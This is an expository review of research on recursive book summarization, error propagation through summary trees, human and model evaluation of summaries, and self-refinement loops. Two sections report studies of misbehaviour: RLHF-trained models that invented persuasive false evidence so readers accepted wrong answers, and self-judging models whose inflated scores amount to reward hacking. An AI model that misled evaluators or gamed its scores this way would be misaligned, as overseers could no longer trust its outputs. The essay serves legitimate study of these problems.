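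The researchers did not systematically measure the shift, but they found that extra rounds of training on passages alone generally led to better-rated first merges. These merges improved even though the summaries being merged were unlike those in the training data for merging, presumably because the summaries were better. Unfamiliar inputs can be easier to work with, so the size of a distribution shift is a poor guide to how much it harms performance.

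During reinforcement learning, some of the model's inputs were its own fresh output. In the full-tree phase, it summarized a run of neighbouring texts at one level and then merged the results. But the starting model, or sometimes an older one, had written the texts underneath in advance. The merge was therefore on-policy for one level down and off-policy below that, whereas in use the current model writes every level of summaries. Wu and colleagues wondered whether it would help to build the trees afresh during training, or to let one training episode cover more of the tree. Longer episodes would bring the training inputs closer to those in use, but the same amount of compute would cover fewer trees, and the reward model would have to score texts less like those it was trained on.

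### What readers of the books thought

For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. GPT-3's training data contained none of them. Two labelers read each book, each wrote a summary, and then they rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model-written summaries were better.

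Summaries written by people scored about 6 on average, according to OpenAI. Over 5% of the summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6, and over 15% scored 5, but most scored well below 6. At this size, reinforcement learning produced significantly better summaries than imitation alone. The gain was smaller for a model with 6 billion parameters. All six nonfiction books were among the 11 books with the highest-rated model summaries, although the model had trained mainly on fiction.

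Whole-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the final summary contains the errors of every level below. The rating standards also differed, because labelers during training compared a merged summary with the summaries that went into it, whereas the final raters compared the whole-book summary with the book.

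The drop is therefore good evidence of inherited error, but much weaker evidence about distribution shift. If unfamiliar inputs made the model worse at merging, they would already have lowered the ratings of individual merges. An experiment could isolate this effect by having people and the model summarize the same passages, then comparing the model's merges of each set.

A question-answering test gives a rough measure of how much information the merges lost. A separate model answered questions about books and film scripts from the summaries alone. It did better with the joined summaries from just below the top level (21.0 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers) than with the final summary (18.5). In a sample of 100 questions, the final summary contained a clear answer to only 10. When Wu and colleagues added the question to the prompt at every level, the number rose to 29.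 Some of the texts in the dataset were the wrong ones for their questions, so neither figure could have come near 100. But the same summarizer could evidently keep many more of the needed facts when the prompt included the question. The ordinary pipeline had dropped them because nothing indicated that they would matter.

### Why training on the whole tree did not help

A model trained only on the first subtree summarized whole books about as well as one trained on the full tree. Its training had covered only opening chapters and one level of merging, whereas whole books involved 200 passages and three levels. More training on the full tree then made the last 175-billion-parameter model noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had already seen this decline in the ratings of individual tasks, so they used the earlier model for their main results.

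They offered several explanations. The first was that they had not tuned the settings for the largest models much, because each run was so expensive.

The second was the quality of the inputs. Summaries get worse towards the top of the tree, and labelers agreed with each other less when the input summaries seemed less coherent to them. Moving to the upper levels too early therefore means training on noisier judgments. Labelers given incoherent summaries could not act as DAgger's expert, because they could not know what the right summary was.

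Their third explanation was the mix of tasks. Summarizing passages accounts for about nine in ten calls when the pipeline runs on a book, but only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning. Compared with the best first-subtree model, the best full-tree model was worse at the lower levels, better at the higher ones, and about the same overall. Wu and colleagues doubted that the task mix could explain the last model, which got lower ratings at every level. But they allowed that it might have become better at merging and only seemed worse because its passage summaries were poorer.

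They conceded that most of these reasons don't explain why *more* training should do harm. They first suspected that the supervised model or the reward model had deteriorated, but neither had become significantly worse on lower-level tasks, which pointed to the reinforcement learning itself. They could not rule out a bug in the code or bad luck in one run.

Wu and colleagues listed auto-induced shift among the things that may have made training on the upper levels harder, but the first-subtree result is evidence against unfamiliar inputs as the main cause of the failure. If they had been, a model that had never trained on second or final merges should have done clearly worse than one that had. Perhaps it didn't because every task in the tree has nearly the same form, a few hundred words to shorten. Or perhaps the passage summaries lost so much that better merging could hardly have shown in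 the final ratings. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

### Errors and habits

The labelers' most common and serious complaint was that the model confused characters. It attributed actions to the wrong characters, got relationships wrong, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or even of the author. Long dialogues and pronouns made this worse, and Wu and colleagues thought joining summaries probably did too. A "she" that is clear within one summary can easily seem to refer to someone else when another summary comes before it.

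One of the sample summaries, rated 2 overall, covers Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*. In the novel, a girl named Finn dies in a car crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost, while her best friend Mo survives and investigates the accident. In the model's summary, the crash kills Mo, but two paragraphs later she is at a wedding, where she notices her mother is alone and sends someone to ask her to dance. Finn does not appear at all. A summary of Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, rated 3, has a brother named Buzz who dies of a heroin overdose and, in the next paragraph, a Nana who dies the same way. The novel has one brother and one overdose. A single reader would probably notice something was wrong in both cases, but the model could not look anything up during the final merge.

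Other errors came from summarizing a passage without its context. In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance. The model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage".

OpenAI's summary of *Romeo and Juliet* makes an even worse mistake by having Romeo buy poison to kill Juliet at her grave, when he actually buys it for himself. The mistake probably comes from a couplet in which Romeo tells the poison to come with him to Juliet's grave, because he must use it there. Taken alone, the lines could mean that he plans to poison either Juliet or himself.

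These two mistakes suggest that errors that make a story more dramatic are more likely to reach the final summary than the facts they replace. Each merge keeps perhaps a sixth or an eighth of the words it receives, and it is supposed to keep the most important events. The next merge would probably leave out a dance, which is a minor detail, but a competent summarizer would keep a marriage proposal because it is a turning point in the plot.

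The summaries also leave out important material. Many read like lists of events that miss the point of the story, and one summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues considered a book in which love or resentment builds up through many small signs. No single sign is important enough to include in a chapter summary, so the book's main theme can disappear at the first level of summarization even if each summary is good on its own. Flashbacks and mystery plots cause similar problems because the importance of an early detail may become clear only 300 pages later.

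The summaries also gave too much weight to the early parts of books. The curriculum is a possible cause, because the model trained only on openings for much of the project, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

Some false statements had no source in the book. A labeler noticed that the summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, included characters who appear only in the trilogy. When Wu and colleagues changed many of the names in a Harry Potter book, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although Voldemort had a different name in their version. Content memorized in training can thus enter the summary at every stage. It might correct an inherited error if the book is famous, but it can only add plausible inventions if the book is new.

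The model's clearest stylistic habit appeared during reinforcement learning, in some experiments where each new round started from the model produced by the previous one. The model came to strongly favour summaries that opened with "[X] reflects", where X was a character's name. Wu and colleagues attributed this to a loss of variety during reinforcement learning and said it needed more investigation.

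The reward model may have slightly preferred such openings, so one round made them more common. The next round started from the resulting model and penalized drift away from it, so keeping the habit incurred no penalty. Once both summaries in a comparison begin the same way, the labelers' choice between them gives no information about the opening.

This feedback affected the model's weights as well as its input text. Wu and colleagues addressed this by starting every round of reinforcement learning from the latest supervised model, which was trained to imitate human-written summaries. Each round could still introduce odd habits, but it could not build on those from the previous round.

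Repetition was a characteristic failure of models trained by imitation. One supervised model's summary of Ann Napolitano's *Dear Edward* says that Edward is the only survivor of a plane crash, then repeats a single sentence about his fame until the summary ends. It received an overall score of 1, while a summary of the same book from the model trained with reinforcement learning received a 6.

### Judging a summary only by its input

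Training didn't penalize many of these errors because labelers had to judge each summary against the text the model had received, which for a merge was a set of other summaries. OpenAI used this rule to save labelers time, which was also why it had divided up the task. Reading the summaries takes minutes instead of the hours needed to read the corresponding chapters.

Suppose the false proposal from *Pride and Prejudice* reaches a first merge, and the model writes one version that includes it and another that leaves it out. Judged against the input, the version with the proposal is accurate and covers an important event, while the other has a serious gap, so a careful labeler should prefer the version with the proposal. The rule therefore trained the model to pass on inherited errors that looked important.

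The rule is still defensible, because the merge step had no access to the chapter and nothing in its input showed that the proposal was an invitation to dance. Marking the merge down could have taught the model only to distrust proposals in general or to rely on its memory of famous novels. The rule assigned the error to the level where it arose, where a labeler with the passage could see it (unless the passage was ambiguous, as it was here). It also made labels from different levels interchangeable, which is part of why a single model could learn them all.

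Wu and colleagues would have preferred to define a merge as a summary of the part of the book it covers, with the lower-level summaries as an aid to writing or judging it. Both the labeler and the model could then go back to the original text when the summaries were confusing or contradicted each other. The reward at the top level would reflect how well the final summary summarized the book. They thought this definition would be especially attractive if the model could also answer questions about the text. In the imitation-learning bounds, it would lower u, the lasting harm from a single error.

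OpenAI did not try this because GPT-3's input limit left no room for the original pages, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labelers' job harder.

An overlapping team at OpenAI soon tried another way of helping labelers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to point out flaws in summaries that answered a question about a short text. The model's input included the text itself. Labelers who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. They also found planted errors 50% more often.

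Most of those texts had fewer than 2,048 tokens, so the labelers could check every criticism against the original. For a whole book, they would again have depended on the model, and Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models could detect that an answer was flawed but fail to describe the flaw.

### What became of the open questions

Longer input limits have removed the original reason for the tree. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 well-known books that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from memory with ones they wrote from the full text in the prompt. The full-text summaries were better overall, but for a few books, including *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the summaries from memory were better in many of the comparisons. Evidently, a model given the whole book doesn't always make good use of it, and a good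 summary of a famous book may depend little on the text supplied.

Merging summaries in a tree remained common for very long documents, usually with prompts alone. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested something close to the alternative that Wu and colleagues had set aside, giving each merge some sentences from the source text along with the summaries. In a manual check of one novel's summaries, the share of correct claims rose from 59.1% to 72.7%. These percentages fit summaries of about 22 claims each, in which case the difference would be only three claims.

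Automatic scores for 194 books were mixed. For the larger of two models, agreement with the facts in expert-written summaries rose from 42.2 to 45.6 out of 100. Of two measures of consistency with the book itself, one barely rose and the other fell slightly.

Ou and Lapata also tried replacing the summaries with source sentences, so that no merge used model-written text. This prevents inherited errors, but the results were worse. Only 48.8% of claims were correct in the hand check, and agreement with the expert summaries fell to 23.5. Too much of the extracted text covered single scenes and casual conversation, and the model had trouble merging it into a coherent story. Model-written summaries introduce errors, but they also condense the story in a way that later stages need. Combining summaries with source sentences worked better than using either alone.

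Wu and colleagues had also asked whether training episodes should cover more of the tree. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains on the whole process, using a simpler structure. Its model reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens and rewrites a memory of up to 1,024 tokens after each one. At the end it answers a question from the memory alone. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, and every memory update in the run receives the same credit. The model therefore trains on long chains of its own notes, and an update that loses the crucial fact is penalized along with the others when the answer is wrong.

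The largest version had 14 billion parameters and got 80.5% of questions right with documents of 7,000 tokens. With 3.5 million tokens, which took about 700 rewrites, it still got 71.1%. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of losing the necessary fact, a fact from the middle of the document would have survived the remaining 350 or so rewrites only about 3% of the time.

The result shows that text can pass through hundreds of stages with little loss under two favourable conditions. First, the question was in the input from the start and could guide what the model kept, which had also helped the book summarizer. Second, a simple program could check the answer, so Yu and colleagues did not need a reward model, which might have had to score unfamiliar text as the runs got longer. Neither condition holds for a general summary of a novel.

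A single reward at the end of a long run gives little guidance about which update was at fault. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz et al., 2026) rewards each update separately. During training, a second model measures how much the current summary helps predict something that will matter later, such as the answers to questions about a scientific paper. The paper shows that this reward alone would encourage fabrication, since a summarizer can score well with plausible text that points to the right answer but has no basis in what it has read. It therefore adds a second reward for agreement between the new summary and its direct inputs, the previous summary and the latest piece of text.

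That second reward is close to the rule that OpenAI's labelers followed in 2021, and by itself it misses the same errors. The first reward adds a comparison with something outside the chain of summaries, which the labelers lacked. Jeong and colleagues report better factual grounding than with ordinary reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, both in reading scientific papers and in long conversations. The method needs training data in which the later questions and answers are already known, and theirs was synthetic.

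## What readers catch when they know the source

A reader of a text built from model-written parts may know the source text, have only the intermediate text, as OpenAI's labelers did when they judged a merge, or have only the final text. Only someone who knows the novel is likely to recognize the marriage proposal in the *Pride and Prejudice* summary as a mistake.

Researchers have tested readers who know the source and readers who have only the final text, mostly using fiction summarized by models from 2023 and 2024. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors people miss when they have only the intermediate text.

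### Readers with only the final summary

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) hired four proofreaders to read GPT-4's summaries of 100 recently published books. The proofreaders, who did not have the books, highlighted every passage that confused them and wrote a question about it.

GPT-4 had summarized each book in two ways. One was hierarchical merging, a prompt-only version of OpenAI's tree. The other was incremental updating, in which the model keeps one running summary, revises it after each chunk of the book and compresses it when it gets too long. The proofreaders marked 840 passages in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones.

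| What confused the reader | Errors per 100 sentences, updating | Errors per 100 sentences, merging |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained person, place or object | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event with key details missing | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Missing reason or motive | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Repetition | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Detail that doesn't matter to the plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
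| Unclear or incorrect language | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Contradictions were the only type of error that merging did not reduce, perhaps because a merge joins accounts that the model wrote separately. In one summary, a man named Proctor marries his brother to a woman who is apparently their mother, which readers can tell is wrong without knowing the book.

To compare more models, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 do the proofreaders' job and counted the sentences in which it found no fault. GPT-4 was about as reliable as the proofreaders, since people confirmed 78% of its marks and 80% of theirs. By this score, 79% of the sentences in Claude 2's updated summaries were free of confusion with chunks of 2,048 tokens, and 91% with chunks of 88,000. The longer chunks cut the number of steps for a book of average length from about 93 to three. With merging, the score was about 90% or 91% with either chunk size.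 Chunk size probably mattered more for updating because an early event has to survive every later revision of a running summary, but passes through only a few levels when summaries are merged in a tree.

The proofreaders favoured the merged summaries, which were more coherent, by 54% to 44% overall, but found the updated ones better for detail 83% of the time.

Coherence is also a poor guide to truth. Claude 2's summary of the novel *A History of Burning* named the wrong woman as the character Hari's mother. GPT-4's summary described his parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. A reader without the book could notice GPT-4's mistake, because the two descriptions conflict, but not Claude 2's. If a later stage resolved such a conflict the wrong way, the summary would look better but lose the only sign of the error.

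### Readers who know the book

Checking a summary against a novel is expensive if someone has to read the novel first. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure for their study, *FABLES*. Five models summarized 26 of these books by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers judged each claim with the full text open. Judging the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours.

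| Model | Longest chunk (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% |

The readers could not verify the remaining claims. Only four summaries had no flawed claims, and Claude 3 Opus, the most accurate model on average, wrote none of them. Each summary has about 23 claims, so even at 91% accuracy, about two are wrong or partly wrong.

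The number of merges does not explain the ranking. With short chunks, an average book had about 60, and joining them in pairs took roughly six rounds. GPT-4 Turbo needed at most one or two merges for a typical book, yet it had a higher share of false claims than GPT-4. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Claude 3 Opus could fit nearly any of the books into one chunk, and its lead may come from this or from being a better model.

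Most of the false claims concerned events or the state of a character or relationship. In half the cases, no single passage contradicted the claim, so the reader had to infer that it was false. In one summary, a character's father pressures him to join the family business, but in the book the father pays bribes to get his son his dream job.

Some errors came from the pipeline. When the last chunk of a book contained little besides the acknowledgements or a note about the author, some models summarized it as part of the story, and the merging step could not detect the mistake. One set of claims focused on the digital age, although the book isn't set in the modern world, probably because the final pages listed the author's social media accounts. Such material affected between 19% and 35% of the summaries from every model except Claude 3 Opus. For two books, Claude refused to merge summaries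 that did not form a logical story, which Kim and colleagues considered better than inventing a connection.

Readers who know the book can also see what is missing. They complained of important omissions in 52% of Claude's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out a crucial character in 23% of their summaries. At least a fifth of Claude's summaries gave too much weight to the ending, whereas OpenAI's 2021 summaries were biased towards the opening.

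Models were poor substitutes for these readers in 2024. On 723 claims from seven books, the best automatic rater was Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its prompt. It had an F1 score of 0.58 at identifying false claims, where 1 means flagging all of them and nothing else. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the whole book and 0.26 with only the passages that the human readers had quoted as evidence.

By 2025 a rater's accuracy depended heavily on how much text it had to search. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, compared several raters with expert judgments of whether summary sentences were faithful. GPT-4o was right 91.6% of the time when it had the relevant passage of about 4,000 tokens. An older method that gave it the whole book reached 52.9%. The relevant passage was known in advance because each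 summary answered a question about it, so the result doesn't carry over to claims that draw on evidence from across a book.

*Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that when models rated short summaries of hotel reviews, some consistently marked too many errors and others too few. More recent work on whole books still often relies on model raters. The judges in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* were language models, so its 2026 results don't show what human readers would have caught. The percentages in *FABLES* describe models from February 2024 and probably overstate the error rate of current ones.

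### What careful readers still miss

A novel is long, so a reader may forget a detail. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using 32 amateur stories from Reddit, most of them less than a page long. Each story had three summaries by different models, 96 in all. Three hired annotators compared every sentence of each summary with the story. A summary counted as flawed if at least two of them marked the same sentence as unfaithful.

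By this rule, 35 of the 96 summaries (36%) contained errors. Subbiah and colleagues classed the error as easy in the 14 summaries where all three annotators had caught it, and as hard in the other 21. Easy errors tended to involve the main events of a story, and hard ones a small detail or a twist of meaning. Newer models made fewer easy errors and more hard ones.

The annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly. Three of the researchers also labeled the summaries themselves, and all three agreed on only 46% of them before settling their disagreements by discussion. They found 19 flawed summaries that the annotators had passed, but missed 11 that the annotators had caught.

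A third group of readers received a list of possible errors from GPT-4. After reviewing all the results, Subbiah and colleagues concluded that 60 of the 96 summaries were flawed. The hired annotators had found 35 of these, the researchers 43, and the readers with GPT-4's list 50. But the list also led readers to reject 15 of the 36 accurate summaries.

One of the missed errors was in a summary that described a story as being about someone who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. In the story, the narrator cuts out a woman's heart and plans to eat it. The mistake is obvious once someone points it out, but the story's double meanings, such as winning a woman's heart, make it easy to miss.

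These results matter for any pipeline that relies on one person's verdict. Someone else can check a labeler's explanation of an error, but they have much less to check when the labeler finds nothing wrong. Of the 61 summaries that the panel of three passed, 25 were flawed.

Agreement between labelers does not solve the problem, because they can overlook the same things. OpenAI's labelers usually agreed on which summary was better, but their agreement doesn't measure how many errors they both missed. In *FABLES*, a second reader checked 115 claims and agreed with the first on 91%. But most claims were true, so two people marking them at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 77%.

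Majority voting can make detection worse, as it does for questions that a model usually gets wrong. If three readers each independently have a 30% chance of noticing a subtle error, at least two will notice it only 22% of the time, but at least one will notice it about 66% of the time. It would be better to collect every reader's objections and check each one, which is roughly how *STORYSUMM* arrived at its final labels.

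The results also depend on who the labelers are. In a preliminary test, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, passed 97% of the summaries, while freelancers from Upwork passed 64%. The researchers themselves passed 55% according to their detailed counts, though the paper gives 45% in one place. A year later, Deng and colleagues found that the majority vote of three Mechanical Turk workers matched the experts on only 68% of faithfulness judgments, even when the workers had the right passage in front of them.

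Errors are also harder to catch when different models share them. In one story, the narrator visits the grave of a cruel mother, whose ghost shouts insults. Three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, all summarized the conversation as pleasant or comforting, so a vote among them would have confirmed the mistake.

### Readers with only the intermediate text

*FABLES* provides some indirect evidence about people in the position of OpenAI's labelers. The quotations that readers collected for it often gave too little context for someone who had not read the book to judge the claim. A chapter summary also leaves out most of the context, and it may be wrong.

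Some inherited errors are still visible at this point. Claude's refusals to merge show that a summary of the acknowledgements can look out of place next to a summary of the plot. Contradictions between two chapter summaries should also stand out, perhaps more clearly than after a merge smooths them over. But if a plausible false statement appears in only one chapter summary, the reader has nothing to compare it with.

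Readers could more easily catch errors that the merge introduces if they have only the intermediate text. Ten short summaries are easier to search than a novel, and the reader doesn't have to remember a book from months ago. But the *STORYSUMM* results suggest that people would still miss many of these errors, since its stories were about as short.

An experiment could settle this by planting errors at known levels of a summary tree. One group of readers would know the book, another would have the summaries that went into the last merge, and a third would have only the final text. The difference in errors caught between the first two groups would show how many inherited errors a rule like OpenAI's misses.

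### Does training for approval hide errors?

The readers in these studies judged text from finished models. When human judgments are used to train a model, it might learn to make the kinds of error that people overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI had used for its book summarizer.

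In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and thirty-five readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers ran this task with two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

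RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the rate at which people approved their answers by 6 to 14 percentage points. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the specialized reward model and from 47% to 70% with the general one. For programs it rose from 30% to 48%. People spent as much time as before, or slightly more.

The trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One made up quotations full of statistics, and the reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The faulty programs became harder to read and often passed the few simple tests the students wrote.

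These readers had access to the source, but reading 5,000 tokens in three minutes would take a speed of over 1,200 words a minute, several times the normal rate. They must have relied largely on the model's argument.

The training has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 87% of the training questions were unanswerable, so the model could not learn to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the stories and could only reward an argument for sounding right.

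Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had shown no improvement. They did not repeat the study with human readers or test the specialized reward model. They also found cut-off text in only about a third of the programming problems, and did not rerun the training for that task.

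Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because people who supervise models in practice can't read everything either. But the paper did not mention these limits, so its results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

The flawed version is closer to a summary tree, where OpenAI's labelers and the reward model trained on their choices judged merges without the book. The original result suggests that training against a judge without the source can reward persuasive errors, although even this isn't certain. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose.

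### Recognizing machine style

Readers who see only the final text might still recognize a model's writing style. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed people 300 nonfiction articles, half of them written by models, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. Four people who rarely or never used models for writing did little better than chance on a first set of 60. They flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human ones, and were confident in their answers.

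Five people who often used models for writing caught 93% of the machine-written articles in that set and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Voting worked well because the five looked for different things, such as favourite words, lists of three, quotations that all sound alike, and experts named Emily or Sarah.

This skill can fail suddenly when a model's style changes. One of the five readers caught 87% to 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But that reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, which used both. When o1-pro also had instructions to avoid typical machine habits, the reader caught none.

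Two studies from 2026 found that most people can't tell machine-written news from human-written news. In *Can Humans Tell?*, 1,054 participants rated news texts and gave human and machine writing almost the same scores. In *Interrupting the Chain*, people correctly identified the origin of 59% of fake machine-written news but only 45% of truthful machine-written news. Both studies used older models, including GPT-4o.

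*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could tell who had written a text and who had supplied its ideas. GPT-4o got both right for 27% of the documents, while the leading models of late 2026 averaged 91%. So a later stage in a pipeline could probably recognize machine-written input if a developer asked it to check.

Recognizing the style does not help readers find false statements. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, and their readers seldom used it as a clue. But readers can notice stylistic habits without a source, so those habits are easier to catch at the end of a pipeline than a wrong name.

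A second pass by a model may make the habits more obvious. In one of the five experiments, GPT-4o's articles went through an extra round of paraphrasing meant to disguise them. The practised readers still caught them nearly as often. When they were right, they mentioned typical machine vocabulary in 88% of their explanations, compared with 70% for articles that had not been paraphrased. The two sets covered different topics, so the paraphrasing may not fully explain the increase.

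## Self-refinement of prose: improvement, inflated scores and convergence

Self-refinement avoids one problem of a summary tree, because the model can read the whole text in every round. But the same model critiques the text, rewrites it and often judges whether the new version is better. If its criteria for good writing are wrong, nothing in the loop will correct them.

### Draft, feedback, rewrite

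Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described the standard form of the loop. One model does all the work, with a different prompt for each step:

1. The model writes a first draft.
2. It writes feedback on the draft. The prompt contains examples of feedback that points to a particular phrase and proposes a definite change.
3. It rewrites the draft in response to the feedback.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback signals that no more work is necessary, or for at most four rounds in the original experiments.

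All earlier drafts and feedback stay in the rewriting prompt so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The model's own text therefore makes up a growing share of its input.

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4's refined chat replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its unrefined ones. The gain was close to zero for mathematics problems, whose answers can be marked right or wrong.

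Specific feedback mattered a great deal in some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote a review to express the opposite opinion, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general advice and 0 with no feedback. The gains also shrank quickly. When the task was to write a text that included up to 30 given words, the average score over the three models rose from 29.0 for the first draft to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds of revision, so each round added roughly half as much as the one before.

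### Better first prompts

That word-inclusion task became the best-known example of a flaw in the experiments. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the prompt for the first draft never clearly told the model to use *all* the words. The feedback step then asked which words were missing, so the model learned of the requirement only after it had written the draft. They added the missing instruction to the first prompt and ran the task again with a version of GPT-3.5:

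| First prompt | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, as Madaan and colleagues reported it | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original prompt, repeated by Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Prompt that asks for all the words | 81.8 | 75.1 |

One added sentence did more than six extra calls to the model, and refinement then made the better draft worse.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found similar problems in the mathematics, coding and dialogue tasks. Some examples in the initial prompts did not match the task, while the refinement prompts were sound. The survey concluded that no major study had yet shown models correcting themselves in general tasks when given a fair initial prompt and only their own feedback.

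The original gains are therefore poor evidence that self-refinement helps a model that had proper instructions from the start. People who write short, vague prompts may still see such gains. For much ordinary prose, no first prompt can state everything that would make the text good. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that refinement might work better for style than for reasoning, if models can judge style accurately.

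### Essays with one model as author and judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 personal essays that students wrote for college applications. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. The dataset dates from 2019, so the students almost certainly wrote without a model's help.

Pan and colleagues had one model act as both judge and author. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10, both overall and on grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original. The researchers ran this loop with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. Each role saw either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series of essays per model.

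They then hired 23 annotators through Upwork. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and all had passed a trial on essays of known quality. Three annotators rated each essay with the same rubric the model used. No annotator saw two versions from the same series, so nobody could reward a version just for being different from the last one. A second copy of the judge also scored each version without the earlier drafts and feedback, and its scores did not affect the rewriting.

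The GPT-3.5 judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. Once the rewriting began, the judge in the loop scored the essays much higher than the annotators did, and its scores stayed high in the last round, when the human ratings fell. A copy of GPT-3.5 that rated the same essays without the history gave scores close to the annotators' throughout. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation for the inflated scores, that GPT-3.5 is biased toward its own prose.

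The gap also depended on how many earlier rounds the author and judge were shown. It appeared when both were shown the same number, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes the changes that the judge overrates.

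A judge may instead raise its scores whenever it can see that the author followed its advice. This explanation fits the results less well, because a judge that saw three rounds of history should then have inflated its scores even when the author saw only one round. But each combination had only 23 series, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Human ratings lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but were rising by the end. With GPT-3.5, grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which both the judge's and the annotators' ratings kept improving. On the other criteria, human ratings levelled off after one round or fell in the last few.

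One of the GPT-3.5 series shows how this can happen. In the original, a student walks through heavy rain to lead a choral speaking practice that most of the team has skipped. The judge gave it 5 for detail and asked for vivid sensory description. The first rewrite changed "I felt a shadow enveloping me" to "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me". This replaced an image with an abstract statement, yet the judge raised the detail score to 8 and praised the sensory descriptions.

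The judge's feedback then called for deeper reflection. The student's essay had ended with a joke about reaching the top three in the district. The next version kept the joke but followed it with two sentences about trust, motivation and collaboration, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. In the following round the author returned the essay unchanged, but the detail score fell from 9 to 7, so a score can change by two points even when the text does not.

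Scores also rose with all five editor models in *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), where a writer model revised stories over five rounds. The paper considers whether the editors simply favour machine prose, and argues from a reading of sample stories that a detailed rubric limits the problem. GPT-3.5 had a rubric too, so a rubric is not enough by itself.

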